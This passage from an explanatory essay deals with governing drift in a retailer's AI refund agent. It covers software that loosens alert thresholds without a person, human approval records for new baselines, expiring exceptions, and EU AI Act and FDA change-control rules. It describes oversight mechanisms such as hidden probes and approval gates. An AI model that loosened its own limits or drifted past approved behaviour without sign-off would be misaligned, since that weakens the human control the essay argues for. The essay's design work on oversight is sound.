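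RiskGate itself can loosen limits without a person. A learning program chooses among seven or eight alert thresholds by trial and error, which Marín and Chaudhary describe as a slow, evidence-based path to less restriction. The program is penalized twice as much for a false alarm as for a missed anomaly, which favors looser thresholds. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly software may loosen a limit and on what evidence.

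Marín and Chaudhary argue that limits should tighten by default because people can reverse too much restriction, while the harm from too little is often permanent. This is convincing for payments, but false alarms tighten limits too. Five false alarms that each cut the refund agent's $100 limit by 20% would leave it at $33 until someone raised it. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge this drawback, and they have not yet tested RiskGate on measured data.

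For the refund agent, it is reasonable to let software restrict the agent for a short, fixed period but require a person to approve any change that loosens a limit. Some automatic restorations also need approval, because returning to the approved value can loosen a limit. For example, if staff lowered the refund limit to $50 during a wave of fraud but forgot to update the manifest, software that restored the approved value would double the limit while the fraud continued.

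### Approving a new baseline

Sometimes the agent's new behavior is better, and the retailer should change the baseline. The danger is that approving the change takes one click while correcting the agent takes a week, so people approve drift by habit. A short record makes approval a real decision. For the refund agent, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Change | The agent should escalate 20–30% of disputes |
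| Reason | Customers can now send photos, so the agent can settle damage claims that used to need staff |
| Approver | Head of customer service |
| Rate in the original trial | 30% |
| Rate at the latest approval | 28% |
| Proposed rate | 25% |
| Expiry | After 90 days, the original range of 25–35% returns unless the approver renews the change |

The record includes the original rate because small approved changes add up. Here the latest change is three percentage points, but the total since the trial is five. With 1,400 disputes a week, those five points are 70 customers a week who would have reached a person at the trial's rate.

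The reason has to show why the new behavior is acceptable. "It has worked this way for two months without complaints" shows only that the behavior has lasted, since customers who couldn't reach a person may have given up. The retailer can test the reason by mixing 100 disputes from the trial with 100 recent ones, removing the dates, and asking reviewers which should have gone to staff. If they pick as many recent disputes as trial ones, the photos don't justify the lower rate.

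The approver should not be someone who wrote the patch or whose targets improve when escalations fall. The expiry date works only if the old baseline returns by default, since automatic renewal would make a temporary exception permanent.

### Legal counterparts

Regulators face the same choice between treating every changed product as new and letting a product drift away from what they approved. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, whose duties for high-risk systems take effect in stages, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

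The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life, under a post-market monitoring plan. This duty fits gradual drift better than the rule on modifications, which is easiest to apply when someone has deliberately changed the system. The refund agent would probably not be high-risk, but an agent that assessed customers' creditworthiness before letting them pay in installments generally would be. A retailer that bought such a system and substantially modified it could take on the provider's legal duties.

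In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and includes an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new FDA review.

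The retailer could apply this idea to its own approvals. It might agree in advance that engineers can reload a missing instruction or return to the previous model version, as long as the hidden probes pass and no limit becomes looser. The head of customer service would still have to approve any change to the $100 refund limit or the range for disputes.
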